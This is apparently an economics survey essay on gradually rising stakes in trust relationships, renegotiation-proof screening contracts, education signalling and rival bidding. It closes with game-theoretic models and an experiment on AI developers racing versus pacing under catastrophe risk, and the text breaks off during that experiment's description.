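Hua and Watson explain why this doesn't happen. The monopolist still profits from a keen buyer who gets a low price, but the principal takes a loss when a bad agent betrays her, so she has a reason not to bring many betrayals forward to higher stakes. She also gets a small but steady gain from a cooperating agent while the stakes are low, whereas the monopolist earns nothing from people who have not yet bought. Shortening the periods removes neither difference.

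Their case of c = 0 helps separate the two reasons. If betrayed, the principal then loses only the rest of the relationship, yet the stakes still start small, at q, and rise gradually. This schedule is worth q/r to her, the same as going straight to full stakes, so her benefit from starting small in other cases comes entirely from avoiding the harm of betrayal. Without that harm, she resembles Coase's monopolist, whose ability to wait is also worth nothing in the end.

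### Who may change the schedule

So far, only the principal could change the schedule. Hua and Watson say that if only the agent could change it, the stakes would start higher and rise at a rate that kept the principal's expected value at zero until all the bad types had left. Every type of agent wants higher stakes sooner, and the only limit is that the principal can always refuse to entrust anything.

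The paper does not calculate an example, but its equations allow one. In the hard case, c = 10 and one agent in five is good. For the principal's value to stay at zero, her earnings from cooperation must equal her expected losses from betrayal, so the betrayal rate must be 1/c, or 10 per cent a year. After about nine years her confidence reaches 50 per cent. Full stakes then offer her an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 10, and all the remaining bad types betray. Working back from that point gives starting stakes of about 0.6, compared with 0.04 when the principal decides. In the two easier cases of the table, the agent would ask for full stakes on the first day, because the principal would still expect to gain from them.

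If the principal and the agent must both agree to change the schedule, the agent still allows every jump but can block stalls. Hua and Watson note that fewer changes can then overturn a schedule, so more schedules survive.

Some of these schedules are better for the principal. One is the plan discussed earlier, which starts at 0.62 and keeps every bad type waiting for 7.3 years. The principal learns nothing along the way, so she never wants to jump. She only wants to delay the last step, but no type of agent would consent to that, because a delay lowers the stakes at every later date until they are full. So the agent's veto can, it seems, partly substitute for a commitment. It assures bad types that the large prize will come on time, which is why they cooperate until then.

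This helps only a principal who would still expect to gain at the last step. With c = 10 and one good agent in five, she would expect to lose 6 there, and no veto can make her go ahead, because she needs no one's consent to entrust the agent with nothing. The plan also postpones all betrayals by bad types to the moment of full trust, so it doesn't expose them while little is at stake. That delay suits a principal who earns a lot from their cooperation in the meantime and loses little when it ends.

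### When no gap separates good from bad

The finite time T depends on Hua and Watson's technical assumption that the mildest bad type's gain is strictly above the cutoff of 1/r. In the worked cases, the cutoff was 10 and nobody had a gain between 10 and 15.

As the mildest bad type approaches the cutoff, the time needed to reach full stakes grows without limit. In the paper's plotted example for the short-period limit, this type has x = 10.0105 and a third of agents are good. The stakes start at about 0.30 and, by the paper's formula, take about 83 years to reach their full level. This type needs almost no growth in the stakes to keep waiting, so they hardly rise towards the end.

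If there is no gap, the bad types still leave in order, but the last of them never leaves at any finite date. The stakes approach a final level without reaching it, and that level no longer has to be 1. For every level above 0 and up to 1, there is an alteration-proof schedule whose stakes approach it. The path of the marginal types is the same in all of these schedules, so one that approaches half of full stakes has half the stakes of the highest schedule at every date.

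One reason to expect the schedule that approaches full stakes is that everyone prefers it. Hua and Watson offer another argument. They let the principal go to full stakes at any time, with all the remaining bad types betraying at once. When very few bad types are left, she would rather do this than stay at half stakes forever, so schedules with lower limits fail.

Assuming no gap seems more natural, because there is no obvious reason to rule out agents who are only slightly too tempted. The practical difference is modest if the stakes do approach 1. With q = 0.5 and c = 1 again, but bad types across the whole range from 10 to 30, the stakes reach 0.89 after about 15 years and 0.99 after about 29. The principal never becomes completely sure of the agent and never quite entrusts him with everything.

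### Relationships that never start

The theorem covers only equilibria in which the principal entrusts something at some point. In another equilibrium, she never entrusts anything. If she did, every type of agent would betray her at once, because they all expect her to entrust nothing afterwards. She is therefore right to entrust nothing. No feasible change improves on this equilibrium, so it passes the same test as the slow schedule.

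Hua and Watson rule out the equilibrium with no trust by further requiring that the players switch to another alteration-proof equilibrium if it makes the principal and every type of agent better off by some minimum amount. When periods are short enough, the players then switch from no trust to the slow schedule, and no slow schedule is enough better than another to make them switch again. This requirement is reasonable for two people who can talk to each other, but it assumes that they can overcome mutual suspicion together.

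It would be unnecessary if some agents had nothing to gain from betraying the principal even once (x at or below zero). Such an agent cooperates whatever he expects to happen next. If the principal entrusts him with a little and he cooperates, her confidence cannot fall. Hua and Watson report that with such agents there is no longer an equilibrium without trust, and good types cooperate forever in every equilibrium.

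The no-trust equilibrium also matters to the slow schedule. If the principal sets stakes that belong neither to the schedule nor to a feasible alteration, she still faces the threat of betrayal by every type. If an agent cooperates anyway, she takes him for a bad type and never trusts him with anything again. Treating cooperation as proof of bad intentions is strange, but Hua and Watson show that this belief is consistent with their conditions. They also prove that, in a setting that includes agents with nothing to gain from betrayal, an equilibrium with trust exists without such a punishment.

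### Patience

The principal and the agent discount the future at the same rate. In many models of reputation, one player is far more patient than the others, so he can imitate any type for as long as necessary. Hua and Watson shorten the periods but hold the discount rate fixed, and neither side gains this advantage. A bad agent can still wait, but he loses something each year he does.

Their theorem does not cover a principal and agent with different discount rates, but repeating the argument for the three equations suggests that the agent's rate would determine who counts as a bad type and how fast the stakes may grow, while the principal's rate would replace r in the exponent 1 + rc. Suppose half of all agents are good, c is 10, and the bad types range from 15 to 30. If both sides discount at 10 per cent, the stakes start at 0.25 and become full after about 28 years. If the principal discounts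 at 20 per cent and the agent still at 10, the stakes start at about 0.13 and take about 42 years to become full. An impatient principal values future cooperation less but loses as much from a betrayal as before, so she is willing to keep only a slower schedule.

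## Slow starts and screening contracts that renegotiation undoes

A principal in the trust game can keep to a slow schedule because some bad types remain, and higher stakes would make them betray sooner. Other slow starts serve only to make leaving a relationship less attractive, and many contracts deliberately give some agents poor terms so that others will not imitate them. In both of these cases, the parties have far less reason to keep the low stakes or poor terms once they are free to agree on something better.

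### A slow start as the price of cheating

The trust game ends at the first betrayal, but in a large market a cheat can often find a new partner who knows nothing about the old one. Kranton's *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships* (1996) shows that cooperation can survive in such a market if every relationship begins with a "bond", a phase in which both partners get less than they could. Anyone who cheats has to go through that phase again with the next partner. Ghosh and Ray's *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (2023) restates and extends a similar theory they first published in 1996.

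In the basic model, all partners are alike, and either member of a pair can cheat. Suppose that cooperation at full stakes brings each partner 1 per period and that a payoff is worth 0.9 times as much if it comes one period later. Cooperating at full stakes forever is then worth 10 to each partner. Someone who cheats at full stakes gets 3 in that period and starts again with a stranger in the next.

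If every relationship began at full stakes, cheating would be worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, more than the 10 from cooperating, so everyone would cheat. Constant lower stakes would not help, because they would reduce the gains from cheating and cooperation in the same proportion, so the beginning has to be worse than what follows. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once a new relationship is worth no more than 7.78, because 3 + 0.9 × 7.78 is 10. The quickest path that achieves this has two periods at zero stakes, a third at about 0.6 and full stakes from then on.

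There is only one type of partner, so nobody learns anything about their partner during those three periods. The slow start is purely a penalty, and it deters cheating only because a cheater's next partner will insist on it too.

### Why two new partners would skip it

Suppose two people have just met. Their relationship is worth 7.78 to each of them if they follow the custom of starting slowly, and 10 if they go straight to full stakes. Neither has to worry that the other will cheat, because a cheat would still face the slow start with someone else, so cheating would be worth no more than 10. They therefore skip the slow start.

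Every pair benefits when starting slowly is the custom, but each would rather skip its own slow start. One pair can skip it without affecting anyone else. If they all do, a new relationship is worth 10 again, cheating is worth 12, and cooperation collapses.

Ghosh and Ray express this as a requirement they call bilateral rationality. A custom meets it if no pair can find another plan that both partners prefer and neither would break, taking as given what each could get by starting again with a new partner. When everyone is alike and new partners are easy to find, no custom that supports cooperation meets this requirement.

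The same problem affects other ways of making a new start expensive. Carmichael and MacLeod, whose work Ghosh and Ray discuss, explain costly gifts such as engagement rings and lavish business dinners as one such way. The gifts must be worth less to the receiver than they cost the giver, or starting over would not be expensive enough. But two people who trust each other's incentives would rather skip the gifts and save the money while others keep giving them.

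A long search for a partner is a better deterrent than a slow start, because by the time two people meet, the search is already over and they can't agree to undo it. A penalty may also survive renegotiation if one side profits from it. Ghosh and Ray describe a one-sided version of their model in which a principal with a lot of bargaining power has the agent work for free at first, as an apprentice. She profits from those early periods, so she presumably doesn't want to skip them, as two equal partners would.

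### How short-sighted partners restore the slow start

Kranton finds that two new partners no longer want to skip the bond if each is uncertain enough about how much the other values the future. Ghosh and Ray reach the same result by adding people who care only about the present and therefore always cheat. The rest are patient but can't tell who is who.

Suppose that 30 per cent of the people looking for a partner are patient and the rest are short-sighted. At full stakes, someone who cooperates gains 1 if their partner also cooperates and loses 1 if their partner cheats. If two strangers start at full stakes, a patient person who cooperates can expect 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 in the first period. If they start with tiny stakes, a patient person loses almost nothing and learns just as much, because a short-sighted person cheats for any gain at all. After one successful period, each knows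 that the other is patient, and they go to full stakes. Ghosh and Ray compare this to the "testing loan" that informal lenders may give a new client.

The short-sighted types also make cheating less attractive to the patient ones. Someone who leaves a good partner will probably meet several cheats before finding another good one. In the example, a new relationship is worth about 7.3 to a patient person, so cheating at full stakes is worth 3 + 0.9 × 7.3, or about 9.6, which is less than the 10 from continuing to cooperate. A pair can't agree to skip this delay, because it happens before they meet.

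This works only if there are enough short-sighted people. If half of those looking for a partner were patient, starting again would be worth about 8.2 and cheating 10.4. The custom would then need an extra waiting phase to deter cheating, but two partners who had just passed the test would skip that phase. In this example, the slow start survives only if no more than about 39 per cent of those looking are patient. This condition is less demanding than it sounds because it doesn't apply to the whole population. Patient people tend to stay with the partners they find, while short-sighted people keep coming back, so short-sighted people can make up a much larger share of those looking than of the population.

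Ghosh and Ray prove that in the two-type model, if a custom is bilaterally rational, no other sustainable custom is better for the patient types. Pairs therefore don't choose too short or too generous a test, even though they ignore its effect on everyone else. They argue that if a better custom existed, a pair could already adopt its terms for themselves. The pair would be even less tempted to cheat than under the better custom, because starting again with someone else would be worth less under the existing one.

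The model becomes closer to the trust game when people differ in patience by degrees. Ghosh and Ray note that a pair might then want to keep some future stakes low, so that impatient types see little point in waiting and leave now. But the partners who remain would later want to raise those stakes, and Ghosh and Ray presume they would do so. They conjecture that in customs that allow for this, stakes rise steadily and eventually level out, much like those in an alteration-proof schedule, but they present this as ongoing research.

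They also leave out one kind of renegotiation. If someone cheats but turns out to be more patient than the average stranger, the victim might do better to forgive them than to search for a new partner. The threat to end the relationship could then fail for the same reason as the slow start, because both sides would prefer to carry on.

### A contract that screens by being inefficient

A written contract can separate types without any risk of betrayal. Suppose a manager hires a worker for a year, and the q units he produces each month are worth 12q − q²/2 to her. Each unit costs a skilled worker 4 in effort and an unskilled one 6. Half of all workers are skilled, and only the worker knows his type. This is a small version of a set-up in *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025).

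If the manager knew the worker's type, she would have a skilled worker make 8 units a month and pay him 32, and have an unskilled one make 6 and pay him 36. These outputs create the most joint value, and the pay just covers each worker's effort. But a skilled worker would claim to be unskilled, because he could make 6 units for an effort of 24 and come out 12 ahead. To get him to choose the larger job, the manager would have to pay him 44 for it.

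She can reduce this extra pay by cutting units from the smaller job. Each unit she cuts reduces a skilled worker's gain from pretending to be unskilled by 2. If half of the workers are skilled, her best offer is a choice between 4 units for 24 and 8 units for 40. Each worker picks the job meant for him, and she earns 20 a month on average. She would have earned 19 if she had left the smaller job at 6 units.

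The manager deliberately makes the smaller job inefficient. An unskilled worker could make two more units for an extra effort of 12, and those units would be worth 14 to the manager. She gives up this surplus of 2 a month to pay skilled workers 4 less.

If she can commit, she offers the same two jobs for all twelve months and expects to earn 240. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) describes this result for a regulator who deals with a firm in two periods. With full commitment, the regulator offers the same terms in both periods, in effect promising not to use what the firm's first choice reveals.

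### What happens after the worker has chosen

Suppose a worker chose the 4-unit job a month ago, so the manager now knows he is unskilled. She could offer to raise his output to 6 units and pay him slightly more than 36. He would accept, and she would gain almost 2 a month. The job was kept small to deter skilled workers from choosing it in month one, and it has already done that.

*Renegotiation and Information Revelation Over Time* (Dewatripont, 1989) studies this problem in labour contracts where the firm knows its own profitability and the workers do not. If both sides can rule out renegotiation, they repeat the best one-period contract. If they can't, the information the contract reveals can make both sides want to change it, so they have to decide how much it should reveal and when. In their survey, Dewatripont and Maskin trace the problem to changes in people's objectives as they learn.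 The manager cares about what a skilled worker would gain by imitation until the worker chooses, and after that she cares only about getting the most out of the worker she has.

A skilled worker can anticipate this. The large job gains him 8 a month, or 96 over the year. The small job gains him 8 in the first month and 12 in each of the other eleven, once the manager has enlarged it, or 140 in total, so he takes the small job too.

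The manager could pay a skilled worker the full 140 to reveal himself at once. She would then expect to earn 229 over the year, hardly more than the 228 she would get without screening.

The principal can do better if she learns less in the first month about which workers are skilled. Suppose she can revise the contract only once, after that month. Under her best plan, about 95 per cent of skilled workers take the same job of almost 6 units as the unskilled ones in the first month. They lose nothing by this, because the contract makes them indifferent between revealing their skill then and revealing it a month later. From the second month on, the worker can choose between a job of 8 units and one of about 4.1 units.

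The manager no longer wants to enlarge that small job. Almost half of the workers who have not yet revealed themselves are skilled, and if she made the job larger, she would have to pay the skilled ones more to turn it down. She expects to earn about 238 under this plan, close to what she could earn with full commitment. But she has to spend a month not knowing whom she has hired, during which she gets too little work out of most skilled workers.

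The plan works so well because the second month is her last chance to revise it. If she could change it again a month later, she would want to enlarge the small job as soon as the skilled workers had left it, so they would wait again.

Hart and Tirole found that when a buyer and seller can renegotiate a long-term contract, the best contract leads to much the same result as selling a durable good without commitment, as in the Coase conjecture. The seller wants to offer better terms to buyers who have held out, just as the manager wants to improve the small job. In their procurement paper, Laffont and Tirole extended the comparison to a monopolist who can sell several units of a durable good to the same buyer. This is closer to the manager's case because the size of the job can vary.

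### The ratchet effect

A worker with a one-year contract at least keeps the pay it promises. If the manager can commit only one month ahead, she can also use what she learns against him. Once she knows he is skilled, she pays him 32 for 8 units from the next month on, and his gain disappears. This is the ratchet effect, which earlier made keen buyers hide their tastes from a seller who could raise the price.

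Laffont and Tirole mention reports of garment workers at Levi's who hid finished clothes to avoid looking too productive. They also point out that even a strong-willed principal might be unable to commit, because the principal may be replaced, as when one government can't bind the next.

In the example, a skilled worker could still get 140 over the year by pretending to be unskilled. To make him reveal himself in the first month, the manager would have to pay him all of that at once, because he can't trust her to pay it later. She would have to offer 172 for 8 units. But an unskilled worker would take this offer too, because his effort would cost him 48, leaving him with a gain of 124, and he could quit at the end of the month. Ekmekci and colleagues call this the "take-the-money-and-run" strategy. The manager could deter him by asking for at least 70 units in the first month, but anything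 beyond 12 units reduces what the output is worth to her.

Laffont and Tirole proved more generally that, with two periods and a continuous range of efficiency levels, no first-period offer by the regulator leads to an equilibrium in which every type of firm reveals itself. If every type did, no firm would make a profit in the second period, because the regulator would know its efficiency. A firm that pretended to be very slightly less efficient would lose very little in the first period, since a tiny change from its best choice hardly affects its profit. In the second period, the regulator would set terms meant for a less efficient firm, and the firm would profit from them. This profit is also small, but for a small enough pretence it is much larger than the first-period loss, so the firm would rather pretend than reveal itself.

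Even when the principal is already fairly sure of the agent's ability, Laffont and Tirole find that the best first-period terms leave a wide range of types behaving alike. Ekmekci and colleagues report a later result by Gerardi and Maestri that in relationships with no fixed end, no agent reveals anything if both sides are very patient and inefficient agents are not too rare. In the example, every worker would then make 6 units for 36, whatever his skill, and the manager would earn 18 a month. Ekmekci and colleagues themselves study a principal who deals with many agents at once and would lose the cooperation of the others if she broke her word to one.

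### What frequent renegotiation leaves

If a contract stays in force until both sides agree to change it, the manager loses less than with monthly contracts. *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture* (Strulovici, 2017) models this case. In each round, a principal offers an agent a choice of new contracts, and the agent accepts one or keeps his current contract. After each round, the talks break down with a fixed probability, and the current contract then takes effect. If they always break down after the first round, the principal has full commitment. The smaller the chance of a breakdown, the more freely the two can renegotiate.

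With two types of agent and under fairly general conditions, every equilibrium approaches a single outcome as this chance goes to zero. In that outcome, the types separate and each gets a contract that is efficient for him. In the example, an unskilled worker makes 6 units for 36 and a skilled one makes 8 for 44.

| Arrangement | Unskilled worker | Skilled worker | Skilled worker's monthly gain | Manager's average monthly profit |
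|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 4 units for 24 | 8 units for 40 | 8 | 20 |
| Very frequent renegotiation | 6 units for 36 | 8 units for 44 | 12 | 19 |
| Monthly contracts, no one reveals his type | 6 units for 36 | 6 units for 36 | 12 | 18 |

Frequent renegotiation costs the manager 1 a month, but it raises her and the worker's average combined gain from 24 a month under full commitment to 25, because renegotiation removes the waste in the small job. So the power to commit is valuable to the manager here mainly because it lets her take more from skilled workers.

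With very frequent renegotiation, the manager offers nearly efficient contracts whatever the share of skilled workers, as long as she is initially uncertain of the worker's type. With full commitment, she would shrink the small job further if skilled workers were more common.

The reason is that she can stop screening at any point and offer both efficient contracts, which the two types will accept. As skilled workers reveal themselves, she has less to gain from continuing to screen. She never stops entirely, because a tiny distortion costs her far less than it saves in pay to skilled workers. But Strulovici shows that this gain becomes negligible as the rounds get closer together.

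He concludes that an outside observer might see almost no changes to a contract even if the two sides could easily change it. The principal offers nearly efficient contracts at the start, which leaves little to renegotiate, and both sides may have set those first terms with later changes in mind.

### When low stakes still protect the principal

In the trust game, the stakes still start low even when the principal can change them at any moment, whereas renegotiation undoes the screening contracts. She has doubts about the agent in both cases, so doubt alone does not explain the difference.

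The important factor is how much the principal would lose to the remaining doubtful types if she stopped being careful. A manager who stops screening still earns 20 a month from a skilled worker, and her only loss is that she pays him 44 instead of 40. By contrast, a principal who goes straight to full stakes loses c to every remaining bad type.

When many strangers are short-sighted, Ghosh and Ray's partners, like the principal, would keep to a slow start, because they would lose 0.4 in the first period at high stakes. If everyone is patient, they would abandon it. The stakes can follow a similar path in both cases, starting near zero and soon rising to full trust, so an observer could not tell from the path alone whether the partners would keep to it.

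Even in the trust game, low stakes can stop protecting the principal, as they did under the schedule that exposed every bad type in the first period. A principal can voluntarily keep the stakes low only if, when she could raise them, she may still face an agent who would harm her more at higher stakes.

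## What rival principals do to a slow schedule

A principal who is still unsure of her agent has a good reason to raise the stakes slowly, but her rivals may not wait. They can hire the agent away by offering him higher stakes, or they can try to reach the market before she does.

### A rival who bids for the agent

Even if the principal could bind herself to all 30 periods of the schedule that exposed every bad type in period 1, her commitment would not stop a rival from making the agent an offer or the agent from accepting it. After one good period, anyone who has seen the agent's record knows that he is good, so a rival can safely offer him full stakes at once. He would leave, because the offer is worth 10.5 to him and the rest of the schedule only 8.9.

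Bad types would foresee the rival's offer just as they would foresee a jump in the stakes. A bad type who thinks an offer is likely enough cooperates for a period, then changes employer and betrays the rival instead. The first principal avoids the betrayal but loses both her agent and her screening.

The alteration-proof schedule leaves enough doubt about the agent to stop the principal from jumping to full stakes, but it may not stop a rival, who has less to lose. In the earlier case with even odds and c = 1, going straight to full stakes is worth 4.50 to the principal, and she slightly prefers the schedule. A rival with no agent of her own gets nothing if she forgoes that 4.50.

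With r = 0.1 and short periods, a rival gains by offering full stakes as soon as the chance that the agent is good exceeds c/(10 + c). That is about 9 per cent if c is 1 and 50 per cent if c is 10. When a principal with c = 10 is 50 per cent confident, her stakes are still only a quarter of their full level, so a rival can easily outbid her. Hua and Watson's game has a single principal, and these figures show only when a rival would begin to gain from bidding. Bad types who expected a bid then would wait for it, and the principal's confidence would rise more slowly or stop rising.

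### A year of study as a trial

Economists have studied early bids most closely in job-market signalling, a theory Michael Spence introduced in the 1970s. It holds that workers may study partly to show employers how able they are. A period of study is a kind of trial whose length the worker chooses, but any employer can try to end it with an offer.

*Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market* (Noldeke and van Damme, 1990) uses an example in which an able worker is worth 2 to any firm and a less able one is worth 1. Only the worker knows which he is. Studying does not make him more productive, and a year of it costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able one 1. Suppose that 40 per cent of workers are able.

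If workers could commit to a length of study, the able ones would study for a year and then earn 2, while the others would take a wage of 1 immediately. A less able worker would gain nothing by imitating the able ones, because the year of study would cost 1 and leave a net wage of 1. The year costs an able worker only 0.5, which leaves 1.5. A shorter course would attract imitators, and a longer one would add cost without any benefit.

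But if only able workers enrol, firms know after the first day that every student is able, so they would like to hire the students at once, and the students would like to leave. If firms did offer 2 on the second day, less able workers would also enrol for a day, and firms could no longer tell from enrolment who is able. Noldeke and van Damme credit this objection to Weiss and to Admati and Perry, who made it in the 1980s. Every employer in the market faces the same temptation as the principal in period 2.

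### Why public offers can preserve the trial

Noldeke and van Damme found that the objection is weaker than it looks if everyone can see the offers that a worker turns down. In their game, two firms make offers at regular intervals, and after each round the worker either accepts one or goes on studying. Let the interval be a tenth of a year. The example then works as follows:

1. At the start, both firms offer 1. All able workers refuse, and so do about 3.5 per cent of the less able ones. Anyone who is now studying is able with a probability of 95 per cent, which makes him worth 1.95 on average.

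2. An able student refuses any wage below 1.95. If he turns down an unexpected offer, the firms take him to be able and offer 2 in the next round. Another tenth of a year costs him 0.05, so waiting for that offer is worth 1.95 to him.

3. An early bid therefore brings a firm no profit. Below 1.95 it cannot attract able students, at 1.95 it breaks even, and above that it makes a loss.

4. Both firms hold back, and on average they offer 1.95 after 0.95 years. The few less able workers who are still studying then end up with 1.95 − 0.95 = 1, as much as they could have had at the start, so they had no reason to prefer either course.

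As the intervals get shorter, the share of less able workers who study falls towards zero. The wage approaches 2, and the average length of study approaches a full year. The outcome is much the same as if workers could commit, even though firms can interrupt at any time.

This depends on how firms interpret a refusal. Noldeke and van Damme assume that firms take an unexpected refusal as proof of ability, because able workers have less to lose by continuing to study. Without that assumption, many other outcomes are possible, including one in which firms immediately hire everyone at the average wage. The waiting is also rather fragile. A firm breaks even on an offer of 1.95 no matter when it makes it, so it waits only because it would gain nothing by making the offer sooner.

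### Why secret offers end it

In *Education Signalling with Preemptive Offers*, Swinkels (1999) assumed instead that offers are private, so a worker cannot use one firm's offer to get a better one from another. Suppose that only able workers enrol and that all firms plan to pay 2 at the end of the year. After a tenth of a year, one firm secretly offers a student 1.6.

If the worker refuses a private offer of 1.6, no other firm finds out. He then has to study for the remaining nine tenths of the year, at a cost of 0.45, to earn 2, so waiting is worth 1.55 to him. He therefore accepts, and the firm gets a worker worth 2 for 1.6. If the offer had been public, he would have refused it, because refusing would have brought him an offer of 2 at the next opportunity.

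Every other firm can make the same calculation, so firms bid against each other for students who have only just enrolled. As the early wage approaches 2, a less able worker can also collect it by enrolling for a few weeks, at a cost of about 0.1. Firms can then no longer assume that students are able, and the year of study loses its purpose. Swinkels found that when education is unproductive, the game has a single equilibrium outcome, in which nobody spends time on education.

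If nobody studies, firms can't tell able workers from less able ones, and competition would give everyone the average wage of 1.4. Compared with the outcome with a year of study, able workers lose 0.1 and less able ones gain 0.4. Workers are better off on average because nobody spends a year on a course that teaches nothing. Swinkels found that when education does make people more productive, less able workers study more than is worthwhile, to pass partly as able ones, and able workers study less than they should.

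The year of study is pure waste once it has separated the workers, like the undersized job in the manager's screening contract, so little is lost when a rival cuts it short. In the trust game, a rival who bids early also removes the protection of low stakes.

Making offers public would probably not help in the trust game either. Public offers preserve the year of study because the student can hold out for a wage that leaves an early bidder with no profit. The trust game has no wage, so a rival who offers full stakes to a proven agent keeps her half of the gains from cooperation. Since stakes can't go above 1, the agent has nothing more to hold out for.

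A trial is harder to cut short if it produces information that nobody can get sooner. Noldeke and van Damme mention that in Weiss's model, employers care whether a student passes the final exam, and a firm that hires the student early doesn't get the result. Kremer and Skrzypacz (2005) added a public signal that neither side fully controls.

### Racing to the market

A rival can also put pressure on a principal without approaching her agent. If the first principal to reach full stakes wins customers that the second will never get, she has a reason to jump straight to them that the trust game leaves out. With even odds and c = 1, a prize worth only about two months of full cooperation would outweigh her slight preference for the slow schedule and make her jump on the first day. With c = 10, the prize would have to be worth two and a half years of full cooperation.

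*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early model of this pressure in AI development, in which wanting to finish first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. Each developer decides only once, so none can slow down or speed up when a rival does.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a race in which firms can do both, to find out when profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention. The paper appeared in September 2026, shortly after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace.

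Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. Its current profit is

e^(mA − nB),

where A is its own capability and B its rival's. The number m measures how much its own progress adds to its profit, and n how much its rival's progress takes away. Since m is larger than n, both firms earn more when they advance together, and the gain from joint progress is m − n.

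A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, advances at a speed g between 0 and 1 whatever the firms do. Only when the leading firm is above the threshold can a disaster happen, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, depends on how far the leader is above the threshold, and it stays the same or rises as that distance grows. The trailing firm therefore can't reduce the danger by slowing down.

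### When pacing is an equilibrium

Suppose both firms are exactly at the safety threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed g and never face danger. If they race, the leading edge pulls away from the threshold, and the hazard may keep rising.

To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh summarise a changing hazard in a single number, the effective hazard λₑ. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing one. With r again as the discount rate, and current profit as the unit, the values are

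pacing: 1/(r − g(m − n))

racing: 1/(r − (m − n) + λₑ).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λₑ ≥ (1 − g)(m − n).

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by advancing together at speed g instead of 1. The danger they avoid must be at least as large as this lost growth. If the danger is smaller, pacing can't last, because a firm can always secure the value of racing by racing forever, whatever its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing is an equilibrium if the condition holds.

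Racing can be an equilibrium under the same conditions, because a firm that slows down alone does not get the benefits of pacing. When both firms slow down, each loses some of its own growth but is hurt less by its rival's progress. A firm that slows down alone is still fully exposed to its rival's progress, so it loses (1 − g)m instead of (1 − g)(m − n). It also escapes the danger only until the rival catches up and moves ahead of the threshold. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium only when λₑ is above (1 − g)m.

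| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(m − n) | Yes | No |
| From (1 − g)(m − n) to (1 − g)m | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)m | No | Yes |

These results apply to strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that react to each other's past behaviour. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)m, such firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race for ever if anyone stops pacing, but again only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing, so the threat doesn't work when the danger is too small.

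### A case in numbers

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with an example in which the discount rate is 3 per unit of time. If we take that to be 10 per cent a year, a unit of time is 30 years. On that scale, racing raises a firm's own profit by 6.7 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 3.3 per cent. Safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. The hazard is zero at the threshold and rises by about 0.36 percentage points for each year of racing, which gives an effective hazard of 3 per cent a year.

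The two cutoffs are then 1.7 and 3.3 per cent. The firms give up 1.7 per cent of growth a year by pacing, to avoid an effective hazard of 3 per cent. Both would rather pace, because pacing is worth 12.0 years of current profit to each of them and racing is worth 10.3.

A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too, because slowing down alone would cost it 3.3 per cent a year, more than the 3 per cent it could hope to avoid. Fudenberg and Koh also compare the payoffs for a firm with a small lead that is exactly at the threshold. If it races immediately, it gets 10.3 years of current profit. If it slows to the pace of safety until its rival catches up, which takes six years on this scale, and then races, it gets slightly less, 10.2 years.

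In this racing equilibrium, the probability of disaster is about 16 per cent within ten years and about 51 per cent within twenty. The firms know this, yet each is doing the best it can given what the other does. As in the equilibrium where the principal never entrusts anything, both sides would be better off in another equilibrium, but neither can reach it alone.

Pacing also has to start early enough. If the leading firm is already far above the safety threshold, a pause means a long wait, and the danger continues during it because the firm's capabilities are still above the threshold. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a leader in this position keeps racing.

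Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth by keeping to it. Greater patience also helps if the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later years. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

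### What a racing rival does to the trust game

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have no agent to learn about, but their shared disaster can be added to the trust game. Suppose a rival's racing creates a constant hazard of 3 per cent a year of a disaster that would end everything for a careful principal and her agent, whatever they do. Because they may not survive to see the future, both then discount it at 13 per cent a year instead of 10.

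The cutoff between good and bad types is the reciprocal of that rate, so it falls from 10 to about 7.7. An agent with x = 9, who would have cooperated forever, is now a bad type. The principal faces fewer good agents and expects to gain less from each, so by the earlier formula her starting stakes should be lower. The danger from a racing rival therefore gives her a reason to entrust less, even though fear of losing the market pushes her to entrust more.

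### Hidden progress

In the basic model, each firm always knows how capable the other is. But AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing an AI model and releasing it. During the lag, the AI model is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor danger.

A firm can now race in secret for a time L before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival may respond by racing too, but it never closes the gap because neither firm can go faster than 1. A longer lag makes breaking away more profitable, so in the middle case there is a longest lag at which pacing can be sustained.

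For the example, we assume for simplicity that the hazard jumps to a constant level as soon as the leader passes the threshold. Pacing then survives a lag of up to about 18 years if that level is 3 per cent a year, about 2.6 years if it is 2 per cent, and about three months if it is 1.7 per cent, just above the lower cutoff. So a lag of ordinary length matters mainly when the danger barely outweighs the gain from speed. In an industry where discounting, profit growth and danger were all ten times as fast, the limits would be a tenth as long, and a four-month lag would undo pacing at a hazard of 20 per cent a year, the equivalent of 2 per cent in the example.

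When the effective hazard is above (1 − g)m, pacing can survive a lag of any length. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator of AI systems such as METR work inside the company. Secret progress undermines pacing because rivals cannot react to it, which is also why secret offers undid the trial in the labour market.

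### How people behave in a race

Equilibrium analysis can't show whether people would pace or race when both are possible. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people act as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each additional round.

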